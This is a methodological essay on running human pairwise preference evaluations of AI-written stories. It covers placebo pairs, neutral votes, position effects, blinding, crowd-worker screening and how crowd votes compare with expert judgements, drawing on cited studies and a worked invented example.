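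I doubt that the 70% figure carries over to stories, because workers will notice if they read the same story twice, whereas people can't tell by looking that two potato chips taste the same. A pair of identical stories mostly checks whether workers are reading. The group could get closer to the food tests by pairing two different stories that one system wrote for the same prompt. Workers may well prefer one of the stories, but not because a different system wrote it.

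### Using placebo pairs as a baseline

If people report a preference even between identical items (a placebo pair), the group running the evaluation needs to know how votes split on such pairs. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) studies statistical tests that compare votes on real pairs with votes on placebo pairs.

Suppose the invented group also collects 300 votes on placebo pairs, and 105 go to the first text, 105 to the second and 90 to neither. If workers treated real and placebo pairs alike, the best estimate of the shared pattern would be the average of the two rows:

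| | First text, or A | Second text, or B | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo pairs | 105 | 105 | 90 |
| Real pairs | 138 | 102 | 60 |
| Expected in each row if the patterns are the same | 121.5 | 103.5 | 75 |

The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts are from the expected ones. For each of the six counts, the group squares the difference from the expected count and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. The two rows are equally far from the average, so the sum is

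2 × (16.5² / 121.5 + 1.5² / 103.5 + 15² / 75) ≈ 10.5

The test has 2 degrees of freedom because two of the counts can still vary once the row totals and the shared pattern are fixed. The p-value is about 0.005, but this assumes the votes are independent, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker.

The test detects any difference in the pattern of answers, including a change in how many people vote neutral, and most of the result in this example comes from that change. If the group compares only neutral with decisive votes (90 to 210 on placebo pairs and 60 to 240 on real ones), chi-square is 8.0. If it compares only the direction of the decisive votes (105 to 105 on placebo pairs and 138 to 102 on real ones), chi-square is 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.11. So the placebo comparison mainly shows that workers found more to choose between in the real pairs. It isn't strong evidence that they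 preferred A, which the group can test more directly by comparing 138 to 102 with an even split.

The comparison can give a strong result even when neither system is ahead. If the real pairs had split 130 to 130 with 40 neutral votes, chi-square would be about 24.5. Workers would clearly be responding to a difference between the systems, but as many would prefer A as B. Christensen and colleagues mention using placebo data this way to reveal groups of consumers with different tastes, which a plain win rate would hide.

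Christensen and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that two of them proposed in earlier work, which is to establish a norm for each product category and test real pairs against it. The norm is the share of people who state a preference between identical samples. They found that the proposed test gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample, because it treats an estimate as exact. In the invented study, treating the placebo shares of 35%, 35% and 30% as exact would raise chi-square from 10.5 to 20.5. If the real and placebo pairs were no different, the shortcut would produce a p-value below 0.05 about 22% of the time instead of 5%. With 3,000 placebo votes, it would still do so about 7% of the time. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-square tests and identified two that have good power and behave well with samples of ordinary size.

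Some researchers instead use placebo pairs to screen people. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe removing consumers who do not choose "no preference" on the placebo pair, and note that this greatly reduces the sample. At the rates Xia and colleagues give for ordinary instructions, this screening would leave three to five of the 15 workers in the invented group.

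For a simple comparison of A and B, I don't think a full set of placebo pairs is worth doubling the number of readings, since the group can test A's lead without it. The full set makes more sense when the claim is about the neutral votes, for example that readers can't tell a cheap system's stories from an expensive one's.

### Neutral votes also depend on the prompt

Even an honest tie between two texts may be weak evidence of whether the systems are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined this in arena-style evaluation, where users type in any request, see answers from two anonymous models, and pick a winner or declare a draw. Its three public datasets contained about 160,000 of these comparisons in total, of which between 30% and 40% were draws.

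Arena rankings often treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues ignored draws when updating the ratings, then checked how well the ratings predicted the next result, including whether it would be a draw. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy improved by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. These gains are small, but if draws carried much information about the models' strength, ignoring them should have made predictions worse. Ignoring the same number of comparisons at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come simply from having fewer updates.

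Tang and colleagues then looked at which requests led to draws. GPT-4.1, a language model, rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 requests from 0 to 5. Draws were more common for requests rated 0 for difficulty (a risk ratio of 1.37, meaning 37% more likely) and for those rated 0 for subjectivity (1.35). This makes sense, since two competent models will both name the capital of France correctly. The most subjective requests led to fewer draws than usual. They suggest this may be because people react more strongly to creative work.

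Across 106,000 comparisons, draws were about equally common whether the two models' ratings were close or fairly far apart, and only slightly less common in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps (risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96). I find this more convincing than the results on difficulty, which depend on one model's ratings of how difficult the requests were. Still, users who choose their own requests differ from paid workers who read stories written for assigned prompts, and a story prompt is rarely as easy or as objective as a factual question.

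The invented group should check where the 60 neutral votes fall. If they are spread over most of the 100 prompts, workers probably found many of the story pairs close. If 20 prompts received three neutral votes each, the group should read those prompts. They may be so simple that any competent system writes much the same story, and harder prompts could then produce a clearer difference between the two systems.

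### Some people hardly ever call a tie

Judges also differ in how readily they vote neutral. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five assigned to each of three categories, compared pairs of paintings. Each made 3,060 judgements, and their individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Differences between the categories may explain some of this spread, but with so many judgements per person, the spread can't be sampling noise.

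Specialists with higher tie rates also agreed less with the group's consensus. The study suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, which would be a reason to encourage people to choose. But some specialists may have called more ties because they found the paintings harder to rank, and forcing them to choose would only have replaced their ties with guesses. The study didn't force anyone to choose, so it can't show which explanation is right.

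Crowd workers have less training than these specialists and much less reason to persist with a difficult pair, so I expect them to vary at least as much. In the invented study, 60 neutral votes come to an average of four per worker. But the total would be the same if three workers voted neutral on all 20 of their pairs and the other 12 never did. The group would then have learned about three workers' habits and very little about the stories. The group should report how many neutral votes each worker gave, along with the total.

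### What the invented group could do

For coherence, I would include one neutral option, labelled "No clear difference in coherence", and tell workers to choose a story if they lean towards it even slightly. The instructions should also say that some pairs may have no difference, to weaken the suggestion that there always is one. Workers who choose the neutral option could then answer a short follow-up question on whether both stories were coherent, both were incoherent, or they couldn't decide. This separates Ana, Carla and Ben without putting three neutral options next to A and B. Dev can still click through it, whatever labels we use.

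The group could also make workers choose a story and then ask whether the difference was clear, slight or too small to notice. Every vote would favor one story, and the group could still see how many were close to guesses. But workers who have just picked a story may not want to admit that the choice was arbitrary. None of the studies above tested either design on stories, so the group should compare them in a pilot before committing to one.

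Whichever it uses, the group should decide how to count neutral votes before it sees any results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose the counting method that gives A the highest win rate.

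## Shuffling the order of presentation

A's lead of 138 to 102 on coherence could come entirely from where the stories appeared on the screen. Suppose A and B are equally coherent, but the interface always shows A's story first, and workers choose the first story 58% of the time just because it is first. A would then win about 58% of the decisive votes, slightly more than the 57.5% it won in the invented study. This tendency to choose a text because of where or when it appears is called a position effect.

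A standard test would treat this as a real difference. If workers had no tendency either way, A's share of 240 votes would vary around 50% with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 240), or about 3.2 percentage points. A share of 58% is about 2.5 standard errors above 50% (p ≈ 0.013). Roughly 70% of studies run this way would find A significantly better. Collecting more votes makes the problem worse, because with 2,400 votes the same 58% is 7.8 standard errors above 50%.

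Researchers can fix the order by accident. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one set of difficult science questions had the correct answer stored as the first of four options, and the interface kept that order. Participants chose the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on question sets with shuffled options. The paper treats the gap as a position effect, but participants who knew some of the answers would also have chosen the first option more often, and the fixed order makes the two explanations impossible to separate. The invented group could make the same mistake by keeping A's stories in the first column of a spreadsheet and showing the columns from left to right.

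### Three ways to shuffle

The simplest method is independent randomization, in which the software randomly chooses which story comes first, separately for each reading. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) used random left and right placement when Mechanical Turk workers compared passages from search results. Over 300 readings, A would usually come first between 133 and 167 times. Even at the ends of that range, a 58% position effect would move the win rate of two equal systems by less than one percentage point.

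Exact counterbalancing removes this remaining imbalance by making each system come first equally often. The invented group could do it like this:

1. Divide the 15 workers into five groups of three, and give each group 20 of the 100 prompts.
2. Pick 10 of the group's prompts at random. Show the first worker A's story first on those 10 and B's story first on the other 10.
3. Show the second worker the opposite order on every prompt.
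4. Pick a new random 10 for the third worker.
5. Shuffle the sequence of the 20 pairs separately for each worker.

System A then comes first in 150 of the 300 readings and in 10 of each worker's 20. A worker who always clicks on the left gives 10 votes to each system. Every prompt also appears in both orders, but each pair gets three votes, so one order is always used for two of them.

With an even number of votes per pair, the group can show each order to the same number of workers. Four votes per pair would mean two workers for each order and 400 readings in total. The group could then compare how people voted on the same stories in each order. It couldn't conclude much from a single pair, since two workers may choose differently just because their tastes differ.

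*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) could be stricter because it used language models as judges, and the same model can read a pair in both orders without remembering the first reading. It labels a pair "order-sensitive" if the winner changes or either order produces a tie. It counts each pair as one observation, because treating the two judgements as independent would double the apparent sample size. Votes from two different workers provide more information than two judgements from one model, but they still concern the same two stories.

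For most studies, the choice between counterbalancing and independent randomization matters much less than using one of them. Counterbalancing is slightly more precise, but unlike independent randomization, it has to be rebalanced if a worker drops out halfway.

### What to log

For every vote, the group should record which worker voted, the prompt, which system's story came first, which position the worker clicked, and how long the vote took. It should also record the pair's place in the session, the order of the questions, and the location of the neutral button.

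The clicked position and the winning system belong in separate columns. The group can't measure the position effect later if it saves only the winner. Saving only the click means relying on a script to work out which system won, and the script may be wrong. For example, if the script counts every left click as a vote for A, A's reported win rate is just the share of left clicks. A member of the group can catch this error by completing a short session, choosing A's story every time, and checking that the results show A winning every pair.

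### What shuffling leaves behind

Shuffling stops a position effect from favouring either system, but workers still respond to position, which adds noise and usually pulls the win rate towards one half.

The calculation uses log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) when a worker chooses A with probability p. They are 0 when p is 50% and positive when p is higher. Suppose A's true advantage is 0.4, so that A would win 59.9% of decisive votes if position had no effect. Suppose also that coming first adds 0.8 to a story's log-odds. When A's story comes first, A's log-odds are 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so it wins 76.9% of the time. When its story comes second, they are 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so it wins 40.1% of the time. The average over the two orders is 58.5%.

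The table repeats the calculation for position effects of different sizes. Its third row is the example above.

| How often workers choose the first of two equal stories | A's win rate when first | A's win rate when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 58% | 67.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% |
| 69% | 76.9% | 40.1% | 58.5% |
| 86% | 90.2% | 19.5% | 54.9% |

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two texts are nearly equal in quality, averaging over both orders multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D². Here D is the share of people who choose the first of two equal texts minus the share who choose the second. In the third row, D is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, so the log-odds fall from 0.4 to about 0.34, a probability of 58.5%. The paper applies this rule to language-model judges, but the algebra also holds for people whose choices follow the same logistic model.

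A position effect of 58% therefore seriously distorts the result in a fixed order but has almost no effect on it after shuffling. At 69%, the loss after shuffling is still small, but A's margin over 50% falls from 9.9 to 8.5 points, so a plain test needs about a third more votes to detect that margin.

The lower figure correctly describes how often these workers choose A when the order is random, but it understates how often they would choose A if they paid no attention to position.

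### Estimating the position effect

The easiest estimate is the share of decisive votes that went to the first story. Suppose the invented group counterbalanced the order, and its 240 decisive votes on coherence divided like this:

| Story shown first | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for the first story |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 79 | 41 | 79 |
| B's | 59 | 61 | 61 |
| Total | 138 | 102 | 140 |

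Workers chose the story shown first in 140 of 240 votes, or 58.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 65%. A study of this size measures the position effect only roughly, so a result close to 50% wouldn't be a good reason to stop shuffling.

A logistic regression estimates the position effect and A's advantage together:

log-odds of choosing the first story = position effect ± A's advantage

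The sign is plus when A's story comes first and minus when B's does. With only two systems, the group can solve this by hand. The log-odds that the first story wins are ln(79/41) = 0.656 when A comes first and ln(61/59) = 0.033 when B does. The position effect is half their sum, about 0.34, and A's advantage is half their difference, about 0.31. Without the position effect, A would win about 57.7% of the votes, compared with the 57.5% the group observed. With more than two systems, the Bradley–Terry model can include the same position term.

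The share of comparisons in which workers chose the first text is a reliable measure of order bias only if each system came first equally often. Otherwise, the first texts may simply be better or worse than the second ones. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) uses the same share to check language-model judges, and takes 0.5 as the expected score for an unbiased judge when the comparisons include both orders.

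In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), human annotators preferred the second of two chatbot responses in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Annotators also rated the second response as more helpful in 39.3% of tasks and less helpful in 33.9%. This similar gap is consistent with a real difference in quality, but annotators saw both responses when scoring them, so order could have affected the scores too. In *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, the correct answer came second in most of the items shown to human annotators, and the paper warns against attributing their choices to position alone.

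The group should also calculate the share for each worker. An overall 58% might mean that every worker leans slightly towards the first story, or that 16% of workers always choose it while the rest ignore position (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 58%). If A's true win rate is 59.9%, shuffling gives 59.6% in the first case and 58.3% in the second, because workers who always choose the first story provide no information about the stories. A worker with no position effect would choose the first story in all 20 pairs only about once in a million sessions, so two or three workers who always choose it would be easy to spot among 15.

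### How strongly position affects people

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested crowd workers for order bias. They recruited 75 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and divided them into 25 groups of three. Each group received one question and 15 pairs of machine-written answers, and each worker chose the more coherent answer in every pair, with no neutral option. Every worker saw all 15 pairs in both orders, which produced 750 ordered pairs and 2,250 votes across the groups. A pair counted as biased if a worker chose the same position both times, and therefore a different answer each time.

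When Koo and colleagues showed workers each pair in both orders, workers chose the same position twice on 20% of pairs on average, counting only whichever position they favored more. The paper concludes that people have biases too, though weaker ones on average than language models. But someone who guessed every time would choose the first position twice on 25% of pairs and the second position twice on another 25%. The 20% is below what guessing would produce for one position, so it doesn't establish a position effect.

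The size of the effect depends on the figure for the other position, which the paper doesn't report. If it was also 20%, workers favoured neither position overall, though they contradicted themselves on 40% of pairs. If it was zero, they chose the favoured position 60% of the time. The result fits anything from no effect to a preference slightly stronger than the 58% in the invented example. Workers may also have recognised some pairs on the second viewing and repeated their earlier choice, which would hide part of any effect.

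Food researchers can measure position effects more cleanly by giving people identical samples. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, had 192 Japanese and 96 American consumers compare six pairs of grapefruit juices, three of which contained identical juices. They found no clear tendency in either country to choose the first juice or the one with the higher code number. They suggest their experimental approach may explain this, but still recommend balancing the order because other studies have found such effects.

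*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) also found no clear effect of order. Students graded projects and then answered pairwise questions about them. Among projects with the same grade, they showed no significant tendency to prefer those they had seen earlier or later. This result concerns the order of viewing over a whole session, not which project came first in the comparison.

Order can have a much larger effect when people don't have to read everything. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used a change on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, which in August 2009 began listing answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. Older answers were up to 30% more likely to be chosen when they came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers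 on the page, so it is probably weakest when people compare only two texts. An earlier analysis of the same change, which apparently combined all the data, found no significant effect.

The most extreme figure comes from *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which showed programmers two suggested pieces of code, one above the other, while they worked. The order was random, yet people who accepted a suggestion chose the top one 86% of the time. Accepting the top suggestion took only the Tab key, while accepting the bottom one took Shift and Tab together. The median time to choose was 6 seconds for the top suggestion and 9 seconds for the bottom one, which Chi and colleagues take as evidence that the choice wasn't automatic. But 6 seconds is also enough time to read the top suggestion and accept it as good enough without looking at the other.

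Random order kept the position effect from favouring any model, but it can't have restored the information lost to that effect. With an 86% position effect, D is 0.72 and 1 − D² is about 0.48. The study's ranking model had no position term, so the gaps it estimated between models may be only about half as large, in log-odds, as they would be if people had ignored position.

None of these studies measured position effects on stories of several hundred words. Long texts could plausibly bias workers toward either story, since a tired worker may skim the second and choose the first, while a careful one may remember the second more vividly. The group should assume an effect is possible and design the task to reduce it. Both buttons should be equally easy to click, and workers should have to open both stories before voting. Koo and colleagues' interface asked workers to double-click to see each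 answer in turn. The question should also treat the stories alike, as in "Which story hangs together better?" Asking "Is the first story more coherent than the second?" makes the first story the subject of the comparison, which might change how workers judge it.

### Other things to shuffle

The order of pairs within a session also affects workers' judgments. In *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016), crowd workers judged whether 30 documents were relevant to a topic. When a batch began with a long run of irrelevant documents, workers later missed many relevant ones and accepted many irrelevant ones, apparently because the run had distorted their idea of relevance. When a batch had similar numbers of relevant and irrelevant documents, workers were more than 60% accurate regardless of order.

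Comparing two stories should be less vulnerable to order effects than judging single documents. But a worker who starts with several pairs of terrible stories may become quicker to vote neutral, and workers are most tired when they read the last pairs. Shuffling the pairs separately for each worker spreads these effects over all the prompts. The secondary questions can be shuffled for the same reason, as long as the primary question stays first.

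The position of the neutral button needs less attention, since the neutral option's place on the response sheet made little difference in Jeon and colleagues' food tests. Placing the button midway between the two story buttons keeps it equally close to both. If the group wants to vary its position, it should do so only between workers, because workers are more likely to click the wrong button if it moves during a session.

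If the first text is always labeled "A" and the second "B", an apparent preference for the first text could be a preference for the letter. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, separated the effects of label and position by presenting each pair in four ways: unchanged, with the labels swapped, with the texts swapped, and with both swapped. They tested automated judges, but the design would work with people. Researchers who only want to compare two systems don't need this design. They can tie the labels to the positions, for example "left story" and "right story", and shuffle which system appears under each.

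### Hiding which system wrote which text

Shuffling does little good if workers can recognise the systems. A worker who knows which text came from the new system may expect it to be better, or guess that the researchers hope it is.

Koo and colleagues didn't test whether system names affect human judges because they thought an effect unlikely, but another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt this. They added a false note that 85% of people believed one system was better, and showed each pair twice, with the note favouring a different system each time. Workers followed the note both times on 47% of pairs, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. The figure was still 35% when the note was an irrelevant remark, such as that a system likes apples and oranges. A well-known name isn't the same as a false statistic, but it also indicates what others think of a system, and hiding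 it has no downside.

System names can leak through file names, web addresses or button codes, so the group should check what a worker could see in the browser. A label that stays with one system can also bias votes. If A is "System Star" in all 20 pairs, a worker who liked its first three stories may start voting for Star without reading closely. The labels "left story" and "right story" avoid this because neither stays with one system.

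Workers may recognise a system from the formatting of its texts, their typical length or an opening such as "Here is your story". The group can use the same font and spacing for both texts and remove such openings with a rule that it applies to every story and describes in its report. It shouldn't shorten or rewrite the stories, because workers would then be judging the edits as well. If an interface generates text live, timing can also be a clue, so both texts should appear at the same time. Chi and colleagues waited until both suggestions were ready before showing either, though they did so to keep delays from affecting people's preferences. They also revealed the models' names after each vote, which suits a public tool that people use for their own work. In the invented study, revealing the names would teach workers to recognise A and B before they reached the later pairs.

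## Recruiting and checking workers, and how their votes compare with experts'

A worker's vote looks the same in the data whether they read both stories twice or clicked a button after five seconds. Researchers therefore have to decide who can take part and then check that those workers read the stories.

### Who may take part

The choice of platform probably matters more than any filter set on it. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They accepted only people in the United States whose past work on the platform had an approval rate above 98%. They suspected 8% of the 50 Prolific participants of writing answers with AI, and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants, but none on Prolific, had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some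 of them were working together.

Karpinska and colleagues tested the usual filters for recruiting workers on Mechanical Turk in 2021. They took 200 human-written stories, each cut to at most 150 words, and had three workers rate each story individually, rather than in pairs, from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance and likability. They used new workers for every run and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

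| Workers allowed | Mean coherence | Agreement on coherence | Mean relevance | Agreement on relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 3.92 | 0.02 | 3.66 | 0.13 |
| Approval rate above 90% | 4.07 | 0.06 | 3.67 | 0.07 |
| The same, with at least 1,000 approved tasks | 3.85 | 0.08 | 3.60 | 0.18 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries only | 4.11 | 0.14 | 3.71 | 0.27 |
| The same, outside English-speaking countries only | 3.45 | −0.01 | 3.25 | 0.03 |

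Filtering workers by location made a clear difference, while filtering by approval history made little. An approval filter excludes workers whom many employers have rejected, but employers rarely reject anyone. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or more. A location filter misses people who hide their country with a virtual private network, and it excludes fluent readers who live elsewhere. A short language test would check more directly whether someone reads English easily, which is what the group wants to know.

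*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, a recent study, recruited only Prolific workers who had English as their primary language, lived in a country where English is an official language, and had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 99%.

### Preparing and paying workers

A qualification task is a short test that workers must pass before they see the real pairs. The invented group could show a 200-word story and ask two questions about what happens in it. This screens out people who can't follow English prose or won't try, but not those who take the test carefully and then rush through the paid work. It also no longer keeps out people who use chatbots, because chatbots can easily answer such questions.

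Practice items teach workers the task. Karpinska and colleagues also recruited English teachers, who said they needed 10 to 20 stories before their ratings settled. Most of the crowd workers rated only one or two. Comparing two stories takes less calibration than rating one, but workers still have to learn to judge whether a story hangs together, not whether they liked it. Two practice pairs with explained answers should be enough. Both should be clear cases, because explaining a borderline case would teach workers the researchers' taste.

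Pay affects who accepts the task and how fast they work. Karpinska and colleagues paid $0.20 per story, or about $14 an hour for someone who spends 50 seconds on each. One of their workers had a median of 13 seconds, which comes to about $55 an hour. A fixed fee gives faster workers a higher hourly rate, so good pay doesn't guarantee careful reading. If the invented stories run to 300 words, a pair takes about two and a half minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Reading 20 pairs and answering the questions then takes about an hour, and at $15 an hour the 15 workers cost $225 before platform fees.

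The limit of 20 pairs per worker helps keep a few people from deciding the result. In the 2021 experiments, a handful of prolific workers rated over half of the stories. The limit doesn't stop one person from using several accounts, though related IP addresses may reveal this.

### Checking that they read

The traditional attention check is an instruction hidden in the page, such as "select disagree for the third option". It catches people who don't read the page, but language models pass it. A check built from the task itself is more informative. For example, the group could pair a story with a copy whose paragraphs are shuffled and ask which is more coherent. Someone who clicks at random has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one such check and a 1 in 16 chance of passing four, so the group needs several, though each adds reading to the session.

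The group shouldn't exclude workers for disagreeing with the majority on real pairs. That would raise agreement by removing people with unusual tastes along with the careless ones.

Reading time was the most revealing check in Karpinska and colleagues' 2021 experiments. Mechanical Turk's own timings were useless because workers accepted several tasks at once and left the timer running, so the researchers measured the time between consecutive submissions instead. One worker with a reported average of 360 seconds had actually averaged 22. Dropping everyone with a median below 40 seconds removed about 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. In one run, this raised the mean coherence rating of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33. Stricter entry requirements (an approval rate of at least 99% and 10,000 approved tasks) hardly helped, since 35% of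 the ratings collected under them still came from workers below the 40-second cut-off.

Most minimum time limits are lenient. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* rejected sessions that averaged less than 40 seconds per pair, which is enough time to read about half of each text. Time limits also miss workers who leave the page open while doing something else, and people who use AI. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, although the difference was not significant (p = 0.118).

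### When workers couldn't tell GPT-2 from people

The same 2021 study then compared the human stories with GPT-2's stories for the same 200 prompts. Three workers again rated each story, with all the filters applied. One group of workers saw only GPT-2's stories, while another saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together and rated both. Three English teachers rated all 400 stories one at a time, the human ones first and GPT-2's a week later, without knowing that a machine had written the second set.

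| Raters in Karpinska and colleagues | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, two stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| English teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from running the same task on three days. On the third day, the human stories averaged 3.46 for relevance, almost exactly GPT-2's score. A researcher who had collected only that day's data could have reported that GPT-2 followed prompts as well as people did, even though many of its stories went off topic within a few sentences. The workers also differed from day to day, so the swings may have had nothing to do with the day of the week. A few people supplied so many of the ratings that a change of workers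 could easily move the average.

When the same kind of workers saw the texts side by side, they noticed the difference immediately. Their likability ratings also differed (3.48 against 2.99), but their grammar ratings were nearly the same (3.83 against 3.82). The teachers also found no difference in grammar, which makes sense because GPT-2's sentences were mostly grammatical.

The study's design may explain part of the teachers' success. They rated both sets, so they had already read 200 human stories when they rated GPT-2's, whereas the crowd workers who rated single stories saw only one kind. When crowd workers saw both kinds together, the gaps between their ratings of the two were about two-thirds the size of the teachers' on coherence, relevance and likability. This could be because a third of the crowd ratings had nothing to do with the stories, or because workers read properly but avoided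 the ends of the scale.

Hiring experts wasn't expensive. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with the teachers, and $262.50 with three certified teachers from Upwork, a freelancing platform.

The side-by-side result is encouraging for the invented group, because every worker in a pairwise study sees output from both systems. But GPT-2 was a weak model, and its faults were visible within 150 words. Workers who can spot a story that ignores its prompt may not spot a subtler fault in a longer story.

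### What a worker can judge after skimming

Short time limits can keep even diligent workers from noticing everything they are asked to judge. In *SWAG*, Pei, El-Refai and colleagues (2024) tested a system in which one language model writes a story while another picks what happens next, such as a plot twist. Workers compared 50 pairs of stories in each of 12 match-ups and said which story was more interesting, which had more suspense and surprise, and which was "more coherent and consistent in terms of plot structure". The stories were up to 5,000 words long, and workers were instructed to "quickly skim" them and spend at most ten minutes on each.

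Reading 5,000 words in ten minutes is about twice the ordinary speed. A worker skimming at that pace can tell whether a story is lively and will probably notice if it changes subject halfway, but will probably miss a contradiction between page 2 and page 14. A coherence vote under these instructions therefore means that the plot seemed coherent on a quick read.

The neutral votes fit this account. They averaged 26% on coherence and 12% on interest, and were more common on coherence in 11 of the 12 match-ups. The stories may have differed less in coherence than in interest, but workers who skimmed them would produce the same pattern.

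When Pei and colleagues compared their system, built on the small model Llama-2-7B, with plain GPT-3.5, it won on interest by 62% to 32% and was level on coherence, at 34% to 36% with 30% ties. They conclude that the method makes stories more interesting with little loss of coherence. Workers can plausibly judge interest from a skim, but the coherence claim depends on their not seeing a difference, and the instructions made differences hard to see. A group that cares about contradictions should use shorter stories or pay workers to read each story in full.

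### Trained writers and general readers can prefer opposite texts

As models improve, crowd and expert votes become harder to compare, because the two groups may want different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages per author. Readers then chose between one human and one AI passage, shown without labels and in random order.

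The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. In one task they chose the better-written passage, and in the other they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the closer imitation. Three trained writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair in each task, for a total of 10,920 judgements in the study's revised version.

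The study reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread here. A passage's odds are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, and the study divides the AI passage's odds by the human passage's. In a forced choice, every win for one is a loss for the other, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If r is the odds ratio,

AI win rate = √r / (1 + √r)

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means AI won about 27% of the time. Treating 0.13 as ordinary odds would incorrectly give 12%. The win rates Chakrabarty and colleagues report for their second experiment, in the lower half of the table, match this formula.

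| Passages and question | Trained writers: odds ratio | AI win rate | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | AI win rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

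Trained writers clearly preferred the human passages for writing quality, while general readers preferred the AI ones, so the result depended on which group judged them.

The second experiment used GPT-4o fine-tuned (trained further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups preferred the AI passages on both questions. Trained writers changed most, with their preference for the AI passages on quality rising from 27% to 58%, though the 95% interval for their odds ratio (1.16 to 3.02) corresponds to a win rate of 52% to 63%. They also agreed more with one another on quality, while their agreement on style fell from 0.58 to 0.54.

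Part of the explanation may be that trained writers noticed the habits of machine prose. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, and the more machine-like the detector rated a passage, the less often trained writers chose it. This link was much weaker for general readers. The fine-tuned passages had fewer of these habits. The detector flagged only 3% of them, and the link between its ratings and trained writers' choices mostly disappeared. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards.

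The trained writers share a training and a professional idea of good prose, and they were comparing the machines' work with that of their own colleagues. Their votes therefore shouldn't be treated as the correct answers, with general readers' votes as a noisy approximation. If the invented group wants to claim that ordinary readers prefer A, it needs ordinary readers, however much experts disagree, but to claim that A's stories contain fewer plot holes, it needs people who will find them.

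### Does low agreement mean carelessness or taste?

The general readers' agreement beyond chance on prompted passages was very low (kappa = 0.08). Two of them chose the same passage about 55% of the time, compared with 51% expected by chance. Two trained writers chose the same passage about 77% of the time, compared with 61% by chance.

Chakrabarty and colleagues expected such a low figure and interpret it as a sign of diverse tastes, but it could also come from readers who clicked without reading. To guard against this, the study required readers to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and removed people who used AI to write these explanations or spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. The time limit caught only people who had barely looked at the passages, since reading two 450-word passages in 30 seconds would mean reading 1,800 words a minute.

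Carelessness can't fully explain the general readers' votes, because random votes pull a win rate towards 50% but can't push it past. Suppose the general readers had exactly the trained writers' taste but cast some of their votes at random. About half their votes would have to be random to lower kappa from 0.41 to 0.08, and AI's win rate would then be about 39%. The actual rate was 57%, so the general readers as a group responded to something that the trained writers didn't value.

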